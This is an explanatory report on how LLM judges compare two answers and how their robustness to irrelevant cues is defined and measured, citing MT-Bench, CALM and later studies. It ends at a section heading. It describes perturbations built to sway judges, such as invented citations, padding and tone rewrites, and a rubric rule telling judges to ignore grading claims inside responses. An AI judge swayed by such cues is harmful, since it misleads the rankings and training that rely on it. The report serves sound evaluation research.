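# Pairwise evaluation with LLM judges, and what it means for a judge to be robust

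## How an LLM judge compares two answers

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates the outputs of other language models. In a pairwise evaluation, the judge reads a question and two candidate answers, then picks the better answer or, if the instructions allow it, declares a tie. Developers run thousands of these comparisons and use the verdicts to rank models on benchmarks, filter training data, and provide a reward signal for training other models.

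In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the approach and, by their account, were the first to compare it systematically with human judgment. The models they tested as judges (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1) are long out of date, but the paper's prompts, terms and main precautions are still current.

### Why a language model does the grading

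Most older benchmarks consist of closed questions. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, has an answer key, so a few lines of code can grade it. A travel blog post about Hawaii can't be graded this way. The older automatic metrics BLEU and ROUGE also work poorly here, because they count the word sequences a text shares with a reference text, and two good posts may have almost no phrases in common. Human raters judge such writing well, but they are slow and expensive.

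Closed tests also miss differences that users notice at once. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, a base model, with Vicuna-13B, which they had made by training LLaMA-13B further on conversations. The two scored 47.0 and 52.1 on MMLU, but 2.61 and 6.39 on open-ended questions that GPT-4 marked out of ten. In one dialogue that illustrates the gap, both models correctly answered a question about what happens to the money supply when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. The user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B gave three variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna-13B wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as judge, preferred Vicuna's answer and called it accurate. The preference is reasonable, but the answer contains an error. It claims that bond purchases may push mortgage rates up, whereas the textbook effect is to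 lower them.

The team wrote MT-Bench to provide material of this kind. It has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing and roleplay to maths and coding. In the second turn of the Hawaii task, for instance, the model must rewrite its first answer so that every sentence starts with A. The team also opened Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

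A judge can also grade answers without comparing them, by reading one answer at a time and giving it a mark, say from 1 to 10. This is called single-answer scoring, and it scales better than pairwise comparison. For each question, scoring *n* systems takes *n* calls, while comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten systems and 4,950 for a hundred. However, two answers of slightly different quality often get the same mark, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute marks to shift more than relative preferences when the judge model changes.

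Part of the apparent weakness of single-answer scoring comes from using short scales. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, a study from the company Scale AI, Subramanian (2026) had current models mark sixteen responses to the same prompt. On a scale from 1 to 6, between 10 and 15 of the sixteen shared the top mark on average. On a scale from 1 to 100, only 2 to 4 did, and the judges' ability to tell a correct response from an incorrect one rose from 51–68% to 72–91%.

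The judge may also receive a reference answer to compare the candidates against. This helps most when a question has one right answer, because a wrong candidate answer can mislead the judge even on a problem it can solve. Zheng and colleagues found this failure in GPT-4. In one problem, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 could work out the correct total of $280 when it solved the problem by itself. When it judged one answer of $115 and another of $295, it listed the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer right. In a small test of ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it first solved the problem in a separate call, without seeing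 the candidates, and then received its own solution as the reference.

References still help in 2026, within the same limits. Subramanian had one strong model write a short reference for each prompt and gave it to 14 cheaper judges. With these references, eleven of the judges reached 90.3 to 93.4% accuracy on a benchmark where correctness decides which answer is better. On a benchmark where many requests have no single checkable answer, grading against a reference did worse than a plain checklist for eleven of the 14.

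### One comparison from start to finish

A judge might be given two answers to the question "Which is larger, 3.8 or 3.11?" Answer A is 3.8, with the explanation that 3.80 is more than 3.11. Answer B is 3.11, with the explanation that 11 is more than 8. Answer A is correct regardless of the judge's taste, so a verdict for B is a mistake.

The judge's input begins with an instruction. In their default prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the model to act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. The criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. To counter weaknesses they already knew about, they also tell the model not to be influenced by the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants. The instruction ends with the output format, which is a short explanation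 followed by A or B for the better assistant, or C for a tie.

The user's question and the two answers come after the instruction, each between lines marking its start and end. In the example, the reasoning about 3.80 would appear under "Assistant A" and the reasoning about 11 and 8 under "Assistant B". The model therefore receives the rules for judging and the material it judges in the same input, separated by little more than those lines. For two-turn questions, the prompt shows both conversations in full. An earlier design split the turns across two prompts, and the judge had trouble finding the reply that the second question referred to.

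Prompts have since become shorter. Subramanian gives every judge the same short rubric, which ranks correctness first, then obedience to explicit instructions, then helpfulness. Length, formatting and a confident tone earn no credit by themselves. The judge must also treat the responses as data and ignore any claims about grading inside them. A generative judge (one that writes text, as ordinary chat models do) must reply with a small structured record containing the winner and a probability that A is better, without any explanation.

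Letting a judge reason before it answers can improve its verdicts, but it takes longer. A language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the words before it, so a verdict that follows an explanation can draw on the explanation. Zheng and colleagues put the explanation first for every comparison, and for maths they had the judge solve the problem first. Many current models reason in a separate stage before the visible reply. Reasoning helps most when the judge has to decide which answer is correct. In Subramanian's tests, reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score from 84.4% to 93.1% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of correctness pairs, but only from 87.8% to 89.6% on LLMBar, which tests judgments of instruction following. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, rose from 65.6% to 84.0% on JudgeBench, but took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop. In 63% of those judgments, it reached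 its limit of 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) before it finished, so the software forced an answer out of the unfinished reasoning.

Software then extracts a verdict from the judge's output. The simplest method is to search for the agreed format, either the bracketed letter or the field that names the winner. This fails when the output breaks the format, which happened in up to 3.8% of a judge's outputs in one of the 2023 tests. For the four generative judges of 2026, unreadable outputs and connection errors together made up less than 1% of calls, and Subramanian counted them as wrong verdicts.

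A second method takes the verdict from the model's token probabilities instead of its written reply. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) takes the probabilities of the option letters where the verdict is due and rescales them to sum to one. If the letter A has probability 0.56 and the letter B has 0.24, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens, then A's share is 0.56/0.80 = 0.70 and B's is 0.30. The verdict is A, as it would have been from the text, but the shares also show how strongly the judge favors A. The probability that a generative judge writes into its reply is text the model composes about its own confidence, and it need not match the probabilities of the option letters.

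Ties can arise in several ways. The prompt may offer a tie as an option, such as the letter C. In single-answer scoring, both answers may get the same score. An evaluator may also call the judge twice and record a tie if the verdicts differ. This last kind is common, and it results from the order in which the answers appear.

In September 2026, the company TypeSafe released Jev, the first of another type of judge, which this report calls a typed decision model. Such a model returns a probability for each allowed option in one pass and writes no text, so there is nothing to parse and no explanation to read. Perplexity, Cloudflare, Microsoft and others released similar models within weeks. The input is a set of named fields and a question of a fixed type, which can be a yes/no question, a choice among named options or a score on ordered levels. In the example above, one field would hold the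 question about 3.8 and 3.11, two more would hold the answers, and the options would be "response_A is better" and "response_B is better". The model would return a probability for each, such as 0.70 and 0.30. One request can include several questions about the same text at little extra cost.

A typed decision model differs from an ordinary model with its option probabilities exposed. Subramanian tested this on Kev-4B, a small open-weight decision model, by putting its base model behind the same interface. The test compared their calibration error, which is the average gap between a judge's stated confidence and the share of its verdicts that are right. (A judge with no calibration error would be right on 70% of the verdicts it gives with 0.70 confidence.) The base model's error was 0.204, compared with 0.058 for Kev-4B. Jev had the lowest error of any judge in the study, at 0.019, while the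 generative judges, which wrote their probabilities as text, ranged from 0.038 to 0.087.

### Position bias and judging in both orders

In the example, answer A comes first. Swapping the order should not change which answer the judge picks, but it often does. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much the order of two answers affects a judge's verdict. They called GPT-3.5 twice on each first-turn MT-Bench question to get pairs of very similar answers, then had three judges compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. All three leaned towards the answer shown first. The test is hard because some of these pairs look the same even to a human reader, and it provides little evidence about pairs with a clear winner.

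A judge's written explanations don't protect against the effect of answer order. In one case, GPT-4 compared two lists of business etiquette for Japan, once in each order. Both times it judged the list that came first to be more detailed, citing coverage of dress code and language for one list and advice on forms of address and eye contact for the other. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so someone who read only one would have no reason to suspect that the order had determined the verdict.

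Position and label are also easy to confuse, because the first answer is usually labelled A. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of comparisons under the default prompt. Renaming the assistants changed this to 11.2% for the first and 28.7% for the second, so a good part of its apparent position bias was a bias toward the name "Assistant A". An ordinary swap of the two answers changes both position and label, so it can detect both effects but can't separate them. Li and colleagues separate them by building four versions of each comparison, in which they swap the positions, the labels, both or neither. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer in all four. When that paper appeared, researchers had not settled whether position or label causes more bias.

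The standard precaution is to judge every pair twice, once in each order, and to combine the results. There are two common rules for doing so, and they can disagree. Suppose that a judge puts the probability that answer A is better at 0.70 when A stands first and at 0.40 when A stands second. (The name A stays with the answer that picks 3.8, wherever it appears.) Averaging gives

(0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55,

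which is above one half, so A wins. The rule "agree or tie" looks only at the two verdicts. The judge chose A in the first order, and in the second it chose B, because 0.40 is below one half. The verdicts differ, and the result is a tie.

Averaging assumes that the order effect shifts the preference by the same amount in both directions, here 0.15 up and 0.15 down from 0.55. One calibration method that Li and colleagues discuss assumes instead that the bias towards an option multiplies the underlying preference, so the calculation uses odds. A's odds are 7 to 3 in one order and 2 to 3 in the other. The square root of their product, 14/9, gives odds of about 1.25 to 1, or a probability of about 0.555, which is almost the same as the average. With only two options, both methods always give the same winner, because under either one A wins if its two probabilities add up to more than 1. The size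 of the preference can differ, though, and Li and colleagues regard the simple product as too crude a model of how bias and preference interact.

Which rule is better depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. In the example, averaging picks the right answer, while the tie rule declares a tie. Had the two probabilities been 0.60 and 0.30, the average would have been 0.45 and B would have won, while the tie rule would again have produced a tie. Zheng and colleagues call the tie rule the conservative approach and use it throughout. Li and colleagues object that it discards information about which answer the judge preferred overall. The tie rule works with any judge because it needs only two letters, whereas averaging needs probabilities. Both rules double the number of calls. To avoid this, Zheng and colleagues mention placing the answers in random order and judging each pair once. Over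 many pairs, the bias then favours neither system, but any single verdict may still be due to the order.

Current judges are steadier than those of 2023, though not uniformly. When Subramanian reversed the order of the answers in 350 JudgeBench pairs, the five strongest typed decision models each changed between 7.7% and 12.9% of their verdicts, while Kev-4B changed 38.6%. Generative judges varied just as widely. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 29.3% of its verdicts, GPT-5.6 without reasoning changed 9.7%, and the two judges that reasoned first changed between 1.4% and 2.6%. Some of these changes would have occurred without the swap, because a judge can return different verdicts on an identical prompt.

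Reasoning does not eliminate order sensitivity. In *CodeHOI*, Park, Chang and Park (2026) used four frontier models to judge rendered simulations of hands handling objects such as dough, rope or a laptop. Each judge saw 120 pairs in both orders, at high reasoning effort. Reversing the order changed between 11.7 and 20.0% of the preferences. The highest figure was for Claude Opus 5.5, which changed only 2.6% of its verdicts on JudgeBench. The two studies used different settings, but the size of the gap suggests that order sensitivity depends heavily on the material. Judges on JudgeBench decide which answer is correct, while judges in *CodeHOI* give an opinion about how natural a hand looks, and any two of them agreed on only 67.5 to 84.2% of pairs. When the two orders disagree, *CodeHOI* applies the tie rule and credits each side with half a win.

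Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results can help a judge that is sensitive to order, but it does not make a weak judge good. It raised the accuracy of Kev-4B, which is sensitive to order, by 5.5 points on JudgeBench. For four stronger decision models on a separate set of 270 JudgeBench pairs, Subramanian found that accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.4 points.

### Checking the judge

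One way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with people's. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from six models. They measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. GPT-4 agreed with humans in 85% of cases, and humans agreed with one another in 81%. These figures did much to establish the method, but they exclude over a third of the votes because they leave out every comparison in which either party recorded a tie, including ties recorded because a verdict changed when the answers were swapped. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans in 66% of cases on both conversation turns, while humans agreed with one another in 63% on one turn and 67% on the other. Guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them.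 GPT-4 therefore agreed with humans about as often as humans agreed with one another, on a task where humans disagree quite often.

Excluding ties also inflates the agreement rates of judges with strong position bias. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 agreed with humans in 87, 83 and 84% of the comparisons without ties. With ties included, the rates fell to 64, 54 and 53%, and GPT-4's lead widened. GPT-4 had about 1,940 comparisons without ties out of some 3,070, and Claude-v1 only about 1,480. The rest counted as ties, many because the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

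GPT-4 and humans agreed least when two systems were close in quality, which is when a judge is most needed. They agreed on about 70% of those comparisons, and agreement approached 100% as the gap in quality widened.

A judge can have high average agreement and still have specific faults. Besides position bias, the same paper found that judges could favour longer answers even when the extra text added nothing. The researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding new information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. All the judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so they could recognise an exact copy but could be fooled by a paraphrase. The researchers also suspected that judges preferred their own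 writing. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 percentage points higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25 points higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, so the researchers drew no conclusion about self-preference.

Human preference is also an imperfect standard because people, like LLM judges, may prefer a well-written answer that is wrong. Later benchmarks therefore use more reliable labels, and Subramanian uses several of these benchmarks. JudgeBench and LLMBar both use pairs, the first to test judgments of correctness and the second to test judgments of instruction following. In RewardBench 2, the judge must pick the best of four responses, so guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. The table shows accuracy, the percentage of items on which the judge picks the labelled answer, for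 the four generative judges, the five strongest typed decision models and Kev-4B. Each result combines both orders.

| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench verdicts that change with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 9.7 |
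| Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning | 70.1 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 29.3 |
| d1-ultra | 84.6 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 9.1 |
| DReX-Max | 83.7 | 88.3 | 87.0 | 10.6 |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 81.7 | 11.4 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 76.3 | 7.7 |
| Mercury-Decide | 79.7 | 88.5 | 84.0 | 12.9 |
| Kev-4B | 66.6 | 71.8 | 57.3 | 38.6 |

The best decision models match GPT-5.6 with reasoning turned off, and on JudgeBench both score about ten points below the judges that reason. The gap nearly disappears on LLMBar. A single pass seems to be enough to judge whether an answer did what the user asked, but often not enough to check whether a derivation is correct. A judge's accuracy is only loosely related to how stable its verdicts are when the answers are swapped, since it can make the same mistake in either order. For example, pplx-decider has the most stable verdicts of the decision models but is far from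 the most accurate on RewardBench 2.

Judges, by contrast, now score about the same against MT-Bench's human votes. On 313 pairs without ties, every decision model in the study scored between 80.2% and 86.3%, and GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 83.1%. Kev-4B scored 3 points below GPT-5.6 here, compared with 18 points below it on JudgeBench. The most likely explanation is that the human voters disagreed with one another, which limits how high any judge can score.

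The accuracies come from a single run on samples of a few hundred items, so differences of two or three points between neighbours in the table mean little. The accuracies also depend on which model wrote the answers. The 350 JudgeBench pairs used for the table contain answers from a GPT model. Subramanian also tested four decision models on the 270 pairs with answers from a Claude model, and their accuracy was 73.7–78.3%, compared with 81.1–84.6% on the GPT pairs.

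## What it means for a judge to keep its verdict

A robust judge keeps its verdict when the only thing that changes is text that shouldn't matter. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests this with CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), a benchmark that deliberately changes what a judge reads and checks whether its choice changes too. Their definition of robustness applies only if the changes leave intact everything that should affect the verdict, and that condition is easy to break.

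### The definition

In a pairwise comparison, the judge's input is

*P* = (*I*, *Q*, *R*₁, *R*₂),

where *I* is the instruction, *Q* is the question, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two candidate answers. The judge *J* returns a verdict *y* = *J*(*P*), which is one of the two answers. A perturbation *g* is a controlled change to one part of the input. If it changes the second answer, the new input is

*P*′ = (*I*, *Q*, *R*₁, *g*(*R*₂)).

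If *g* changes the instruction, the new input is *P*′ = (*g*(*I*), *Q*, *R*₁, *R*₂). The judge then gives a second verdict, *y*′ = *J*(*P*′). The judge is robust to *g* on this pair if *y*′ = *y*. Otherwise its verdict has flipped.

In the comparison of 3.8 and 3.11, let *R*₁ be the correct answer, 3.8, and *R*₂ the wrong one. Suppose *g* appends "I hope this helps, and have a lovely day!" to *R*₂. The added sentence, or cue, has nothing to do with decimals, and *R*₂ is still wrong. A judge that picked 3.8 the first time should pick it again. A judge that picked 3.11 both times is also robust by this definition, although it is wrong.

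The verdict *y* is the answer the judge prefers, not that answer's position or label, so *y* stays the same if the two answers swap places and the judge still prefers 3.8.

Under this definition, only a flip counts as a changed verdict. If a typed decision model gives 3.8 a probability of 0.70 before the perturbation and 0.55 after it, the model has kept its verdict, even though it has lost most of its preference. The requirement is much stricter for single-answer scores, because a judge fails if it misses the original mark by a single point. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND tested judges on student essays marked from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected mark to only four of ten paraphrased essays, yet its marks across the benchmark were off by an average of 0.34 points.

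### The added text must leave the merits unchanged

The definition only makes sense if the perturbation doesn't change which answer deserves to win. Ye and colleagues require a perturbation to preserve the correctness of an answer and, as far as possible, its meaning. They also require it to be noticeable, since a trivial change can't expose a bias. These requirements conflict because a heavier rewrite is more likely to expose a bias but also more likely to alter the answer's correctness or meaning.

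Some perturbations meet the condition easily. Swapping the order of the answers changes none of their words. CALM's distraction test adds an irrelevant remark to the instruction, such as that Assistant A loves eating pasta. Rewriting an answer or adding a claim to it is more likely to violate the condition.

Padding, for example, can justify a changed verdict. An answer that takes three paragraphs to make a one-paragraph point is less useful to most readers, and judges usually have instructions to consider helpfulness. If the two answers were close in quality and the better one was padded, a judge that now prefers the other may be right. A switch to the padded answer is much harder to defend, because the padding adds no new information.

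A false citation raises a similar problem. One of CALM's examples attaches a made-up textbook reference to the claim that 3.11 is larger than 3.8. The reference is no evidence for the claim, so a judge that is persuaded by it has made a mistake. But an invented source is itself a false statement, and a reader who spots one has a fair reason to distrust the rest of the answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran nine of CALM's twelve bias tests on eight typed decision models and seven LLM judges, and found that the decision models tended to turn away from answers with citations. The citations in their tests were also invented, and some were implausible, so they leave open whether this is bias or sound judgment. They also noticed that most of the citations in CALM's released data seem to belong to other questions, and a judge can reasonably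 mark down an answer for citing a book on an unrelated subject.

Whether the definition holds can also depend on which answer receives the cue. A false citation can only make an answer worse, so if it is added to the worse answer, the better one should still win. But adding it to the better answer could reverse their order if the two were nearly equal.

Changes of tone are the hardest case. One of CALM's questions is whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Two answers correctly say no, one in formal prose and the other in slang. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the formal answer because it was clear and professional. An LLM then rewrote that answer in an angry voice, with phrases such as "not rocket science" and "Get it right!". The judge now called it condescending and described the slangy answer as more palatable. Ye and colleagues present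 this as bias, but a user might also find a rude answer less helpful. The judge also called both versions of the formal answer accurate, although they wrongly place "laughter" after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever".

To check whether CALM's rewrites preserve the content of the answers, Subramanian had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 compare each rewrite with its original. A rewrite passed if both models found the final answer and the substance unchanged. The pass rate was between 83% and 100% for most cues but only 6% for the invented quotation, perhaps because a quotation adds a statement to the answer. Excluding the failed rewrites changed the robustness rates by at most a few points, and Subramanian concludes that the flips under emotional rewrites are due to bias in the judges.

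The audit doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the part of CALM that supplies these rewrites, both answers to a question are meant to be correct and complete, and one is better because it is clearer and more coherent. Lukassen and colleagues point out that an emotional rewrite can also damage clarity and coherence. An audit of the final answer and the substance could easily miss such damage, and the two auditors were also among the judges being tested. To find out how much of the effect comes from tone alone, researchers would need rewrites that change the tone but not the clarity.

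### Robustness, accuracy and repeatability

A judge that always picks the answer shown first will never change its verdict when text is appended to either answer or when it receives the same prompt again. But it is useless, because if the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, the judge is right only half of the time.

Lukassen and colleagues found that the better answer always comes first in CALM's released data, so they shuffled the order before running their own tests. A judge that always picks the first answer would have scored perfectly on the unshuffled data, but swapping the answers would flip every verdict. A judge that always picks the longer answer would keep its verdicts after a swap, but would change them if someone padded the shorter answer until it was the longer one. Robustness is therefore always specific to a particular perturbation, and a high score on one is little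 evidence of robustness to another.

Repeatability is whether a judge gives the same verdict when it receives the same prompt twice, and it is separate from both robustness and accuracy. Because the two verdicts can differ by chance, anyone testing robustness also needs to send the original prompt again.

Current typed decision models show that a judge can repeat its verdicts consistently and still be inaccurate and biased. Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice, and Kev-4B returned the same verdict every time. But it was right on only 65% of pairs from public preference datasets, and it was biased in eight of the study's twelve tests, more than any other decision model. Solar Decide was biased in only three tests, the fewest of the eight models, but it changed about one in ten verdicts when given the same preference prompt again. This noise left seven of its twelve tests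 inconclusive, so the low number of biases found is weak evidence that it is robust.

In practice, consistent judges tend to be accurate. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency without human labels. For each of 650 questions, they collected six answers and had the judge compare all 15 pairs in both orders. Their first measure is the share of pairs for which the judge's preference changes with the order. The second is the smallest number of preferences that would have to change for the judge's choices to fit a single ranking. If a judge prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, no ranking fits, so at least one preference has to change.

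Across 13 models, both measures closely tracked accuracy on benchmarks with known labels. The rank correlation, which has a magnitude of 1 when two lists order the models in the same way, was about 0.80 with the adversarial part of LLMBar and 0.88–0.89 with RewardBench 2. Still, a judge would get a perfect score on both measures if it declared every pair a tie, or if it always chose the longer answer and called answers of equal length a tie. The correlation holds for these existing models, but it could disappear if developers trained a judge for consistency alone.

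Even the most consistent judges in that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep their preferences in nearly a quarter of the hard cases, where all six answers came from the same model. In the same test, human evaluators' verdicts also differed between the two orders on up to 33% of pairs.

### Which flips do harm

When the better answer is known, each pair has one of four outcomes.

| Verdict before | Verdict after | Flip? | Result |
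|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | The judge stays correct |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | The cue has caused an error |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | The cue has removed an error |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | The original error remains |

A flip from right to wrong does direct harm. A verdict that is wrong both times also does harm, but it counts towards the judge's robustness. A flip from wrong to right improves the result, but for a bad reason, because the judge responded to the cue rather than to the quality of the answers.

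A judge's accuracy can stay the same even when a cue changes many of its verdicts. Suppose a judge is right on 70 of 100 pairs, and a cue turns ten right verdicts wrong and ten wrong verdicts right. The judge is still right on 70 pairs, but 20 verdicts have flipped, so its robustness is 80%. The change in accuracy is the share of pairs that flip from wrong to right minus the share that flip from right to wrong, so opposite flips cancel out.

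The harm also depends on which answer has the cue. A judge that rewards the cue is misled when the worse answer has it, and a judge that punishes the cue is misled when the better answer has it. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the median typed decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had a false citation, but fell to 41%, which is worse than guessing, when the better answer had one. The judges avoided the citation in both cases, which happened to lead them to the better answer in the first. A researcher who tested only that case might have concluded that false citations help these judges.

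Sorting flips in this way requires a trustworthy label, which isn't always available. In one CALM pair, the task is to translate into English a Turkish sentence that begins with "my purpose here". The answer labelled as better has "The purpose here", while the other correctly has "My". The preferred answer explains its steps at greater length, as the prompt requested, but the other is arguably the more faithful translation, so it is hard to say which verdict is right. It is still easy to check whether a judge gives the same verdict before and after a perturbation, because that only requires comparing the judge's own verdicts.

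### Tests where the verdict should change

A judge can pass every test described so far by ignoring the content of the answers. Some tests therefore make a change that should flip the verdict.

In CALM's version, an LLM rewrites the better answer so that its reasoning no longer makes sense. In the running example, the answer might still correctly conclude that 3.8 is larger, but argue that this is because it has fewer digits. The other answer in these pairs normally reaches the correct conclusion too, so it is now the better one, and a judge that keeps its original verdict has overlooked the fallacy.

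Current judges rarely keep their verdict when a fallacy is inserted into an answer's reasoning. In Subramanian's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Kev-4B caught the fallacy 97% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 caught it 93% of the time. Four other typed decision models scored between 95% and 98%. The sample had 150 items, so the gap between Haiku and Opus is about six items. Lukassen and colleagues also found that, for the median typed decision model, the broken reasoning lowered the probability of the damaged answer by an average of 0.83.

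These scores show that the test is easy. The six judges that Ye and colleagues tested in 2024 already passed between 91.7% and 98.5% of the time. Kev-4B, which nearly always detects the broken reasoning, still gets about a third of JudgeBench wrong. CALM's prompt was for completely chaotic logic, which is much easier to detect than one wrong step in a careful derivation.

CALM's scoring rule also has a small flaw. It counts any changed verdict as correct, on the assumption that the judge picked the better answer at first. If a judge first picked the worse answer and picks it again after the other answer has lost its logic, the second verdict is right, but the rule counts it as a failure. This matters little for judges that start out right on 99% of these pairs, as several current ones do, but more for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which started out right on only 86% in tests by Lukassen and colleagues.

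The harness from RAND includes a similar test, called a label flip, for judges that grade one response at a time. An LLM rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the grading rules but keeps its topic and structure, and the judge should then reverse its decision. The harness also runs tests where the grade should stay the same, such as changes in spacing, paraphrases and identical repeats. Using both kinds of test catches judges that never change their grade as well as judges that change it every time.

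Dev and colleagues extended the idea to transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks. They edited 16 transcripts to introduce violations and 16 others to bring them closer to what the grading rules require. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations, while Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. On the improved transcripts, Opus gave the expected grade to 15 of 16 and Gemini to 12. Opus was more likely to miss violations and Gemini to report ones that weren't there. The samples are small and the judges are from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Human reviewers also had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations. Such checks matter because a test is valid only if the edit affects merit as intended, whether the verdict is expected to flip or stay the same.

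### Average and worst-case robustness

Two measures summarise how well a judge withstands the different cues it may face. Average robustness is the share of verdicts the judge keeps under a typical cue. Worst-case robustness is the share of pairs for which the judge keeps its verdict under every cue.

Average robustness can differ greatly from the share of verdicts that survive every cue. Suppose ten cues are each tested on the same 100 pairs, and each flips five verdicts. The average robustness is 95%. If each cue flips a different five pairs, only 50% of the pairs survive all ten cues. If every cue flips the same five pairs, 95% survive. If the flips are independent, the expected share is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The average is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

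The average is often more useful for a ranking built from thousands of ordinary answers, because most answers contain only a few of these cues. The worst case matters when a single verdict has serious consequences, or when someone can try one cue after another until the judge gives the verdict they want.

Most published rates are averages. Lukassen and colleagues, for example, tested four emotional tones on each of the two answers and pooled the eight versions into one rate, which doesn't show how many pairs would keep their verdict in all eight.

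In CALM's position test with three or four candidate answers, Ye and colleagues rotated the answers through different orders and counted a failure if the judge's choice changed in any of them. Most judges scored below 50%, lower than with two answers. This worst-case rule may explain part of the drop, because four answers have three other rotations and two answers have only one other order. A judge with an independent 80% chance of keeping its choice in each new order would pass 80% of the time with two answers but only 0.8³, or about 51%, with four.

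Chance changes also accumulate under a worst-case rule. If Solar Decide's chance changes were spread evenly over all pairs, only about 37% of its verdicts would stay the same across ten repeats of an identical prompt with no cue. Chance changes probably cluster on close calls, so the actual share is probably higher. A fair worst-case test with ten cues would therefore need ten repeats without a cue for comparison.

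## How robustness is measured

Researchers measure robustness by counting how many of a judge's verdicts stay the same after a perturbation. To separate the effect of the perturbation from chance, they need verdicts for each pair on the original prompt, the perturbed prompt and an exact repeat of the original.

### The basic rates

Ye and colleagues defined the two main rates for CALM. Suppose a test has *n* perturbed prompts. For prompt *i*, let *yᵢ* be the verdict on the original, *yᵢ*′ the verdict on the perturbed version and *yᵢ*″ the verdict on the repetition. If #(…) stands for the number of prompts that meet a condition, the robustness rate (RR) and the consistency rate (CR) are

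RR = #(*yᵢ*′ = *yᵢ*) / *n*

CR = #(*yᵢ*″ = *yᵢ*) / *n*.

If there is a label *cᵢ* for the better answer, the same verdicts also give the judge's accuracy before and after the perturbation:

accuracy before = #(*yᵢ* = *cᵢ*) / *n*

accuracy after = #(*yᵢ*′ = *cᵢ*) / *n*.

RR can be misleading without CR. In one of CALM's tests, the names of real models replace "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". GPT-4-Turbo's RR in this test was 0.858, which suggests that the names changed about 14% of its verdicts. But its CR on the same dataset was 0.856, so simply repeating the evaluation changed about as many. Ye and colleagues reported both rates but did not subtract one from the other.

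How often verdicts change by chance depends on the judge and on settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks among the likely next tokens. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges at temperature 1.0 changed about 14% of their pairwise verdicts when they repeated the same comparisons. The verdict never changed on many of the 29 tasks, but on others it was close to a coin toss.

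Some of this randomness often remains even at a temperature of zero, which should remove it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports flip rates from ten runs of each judge at temperature zero with a fixed model version. The rates ranged from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to between 5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, attribute part of the variation to the way servers process requests in batches. The batch can affect which code does the arithmetic, and a tiny numerical difference is enough to change a verdict when the judge assigns both options nearly equal probability.

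Since the chance rate differs so much between judges, researchers have to measure it for each one. Running each item more than a few times changes the overall estimate very little. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compared three identical runs per item with six and found that the estimated chance rate changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

### Subtracting the changes due to chance

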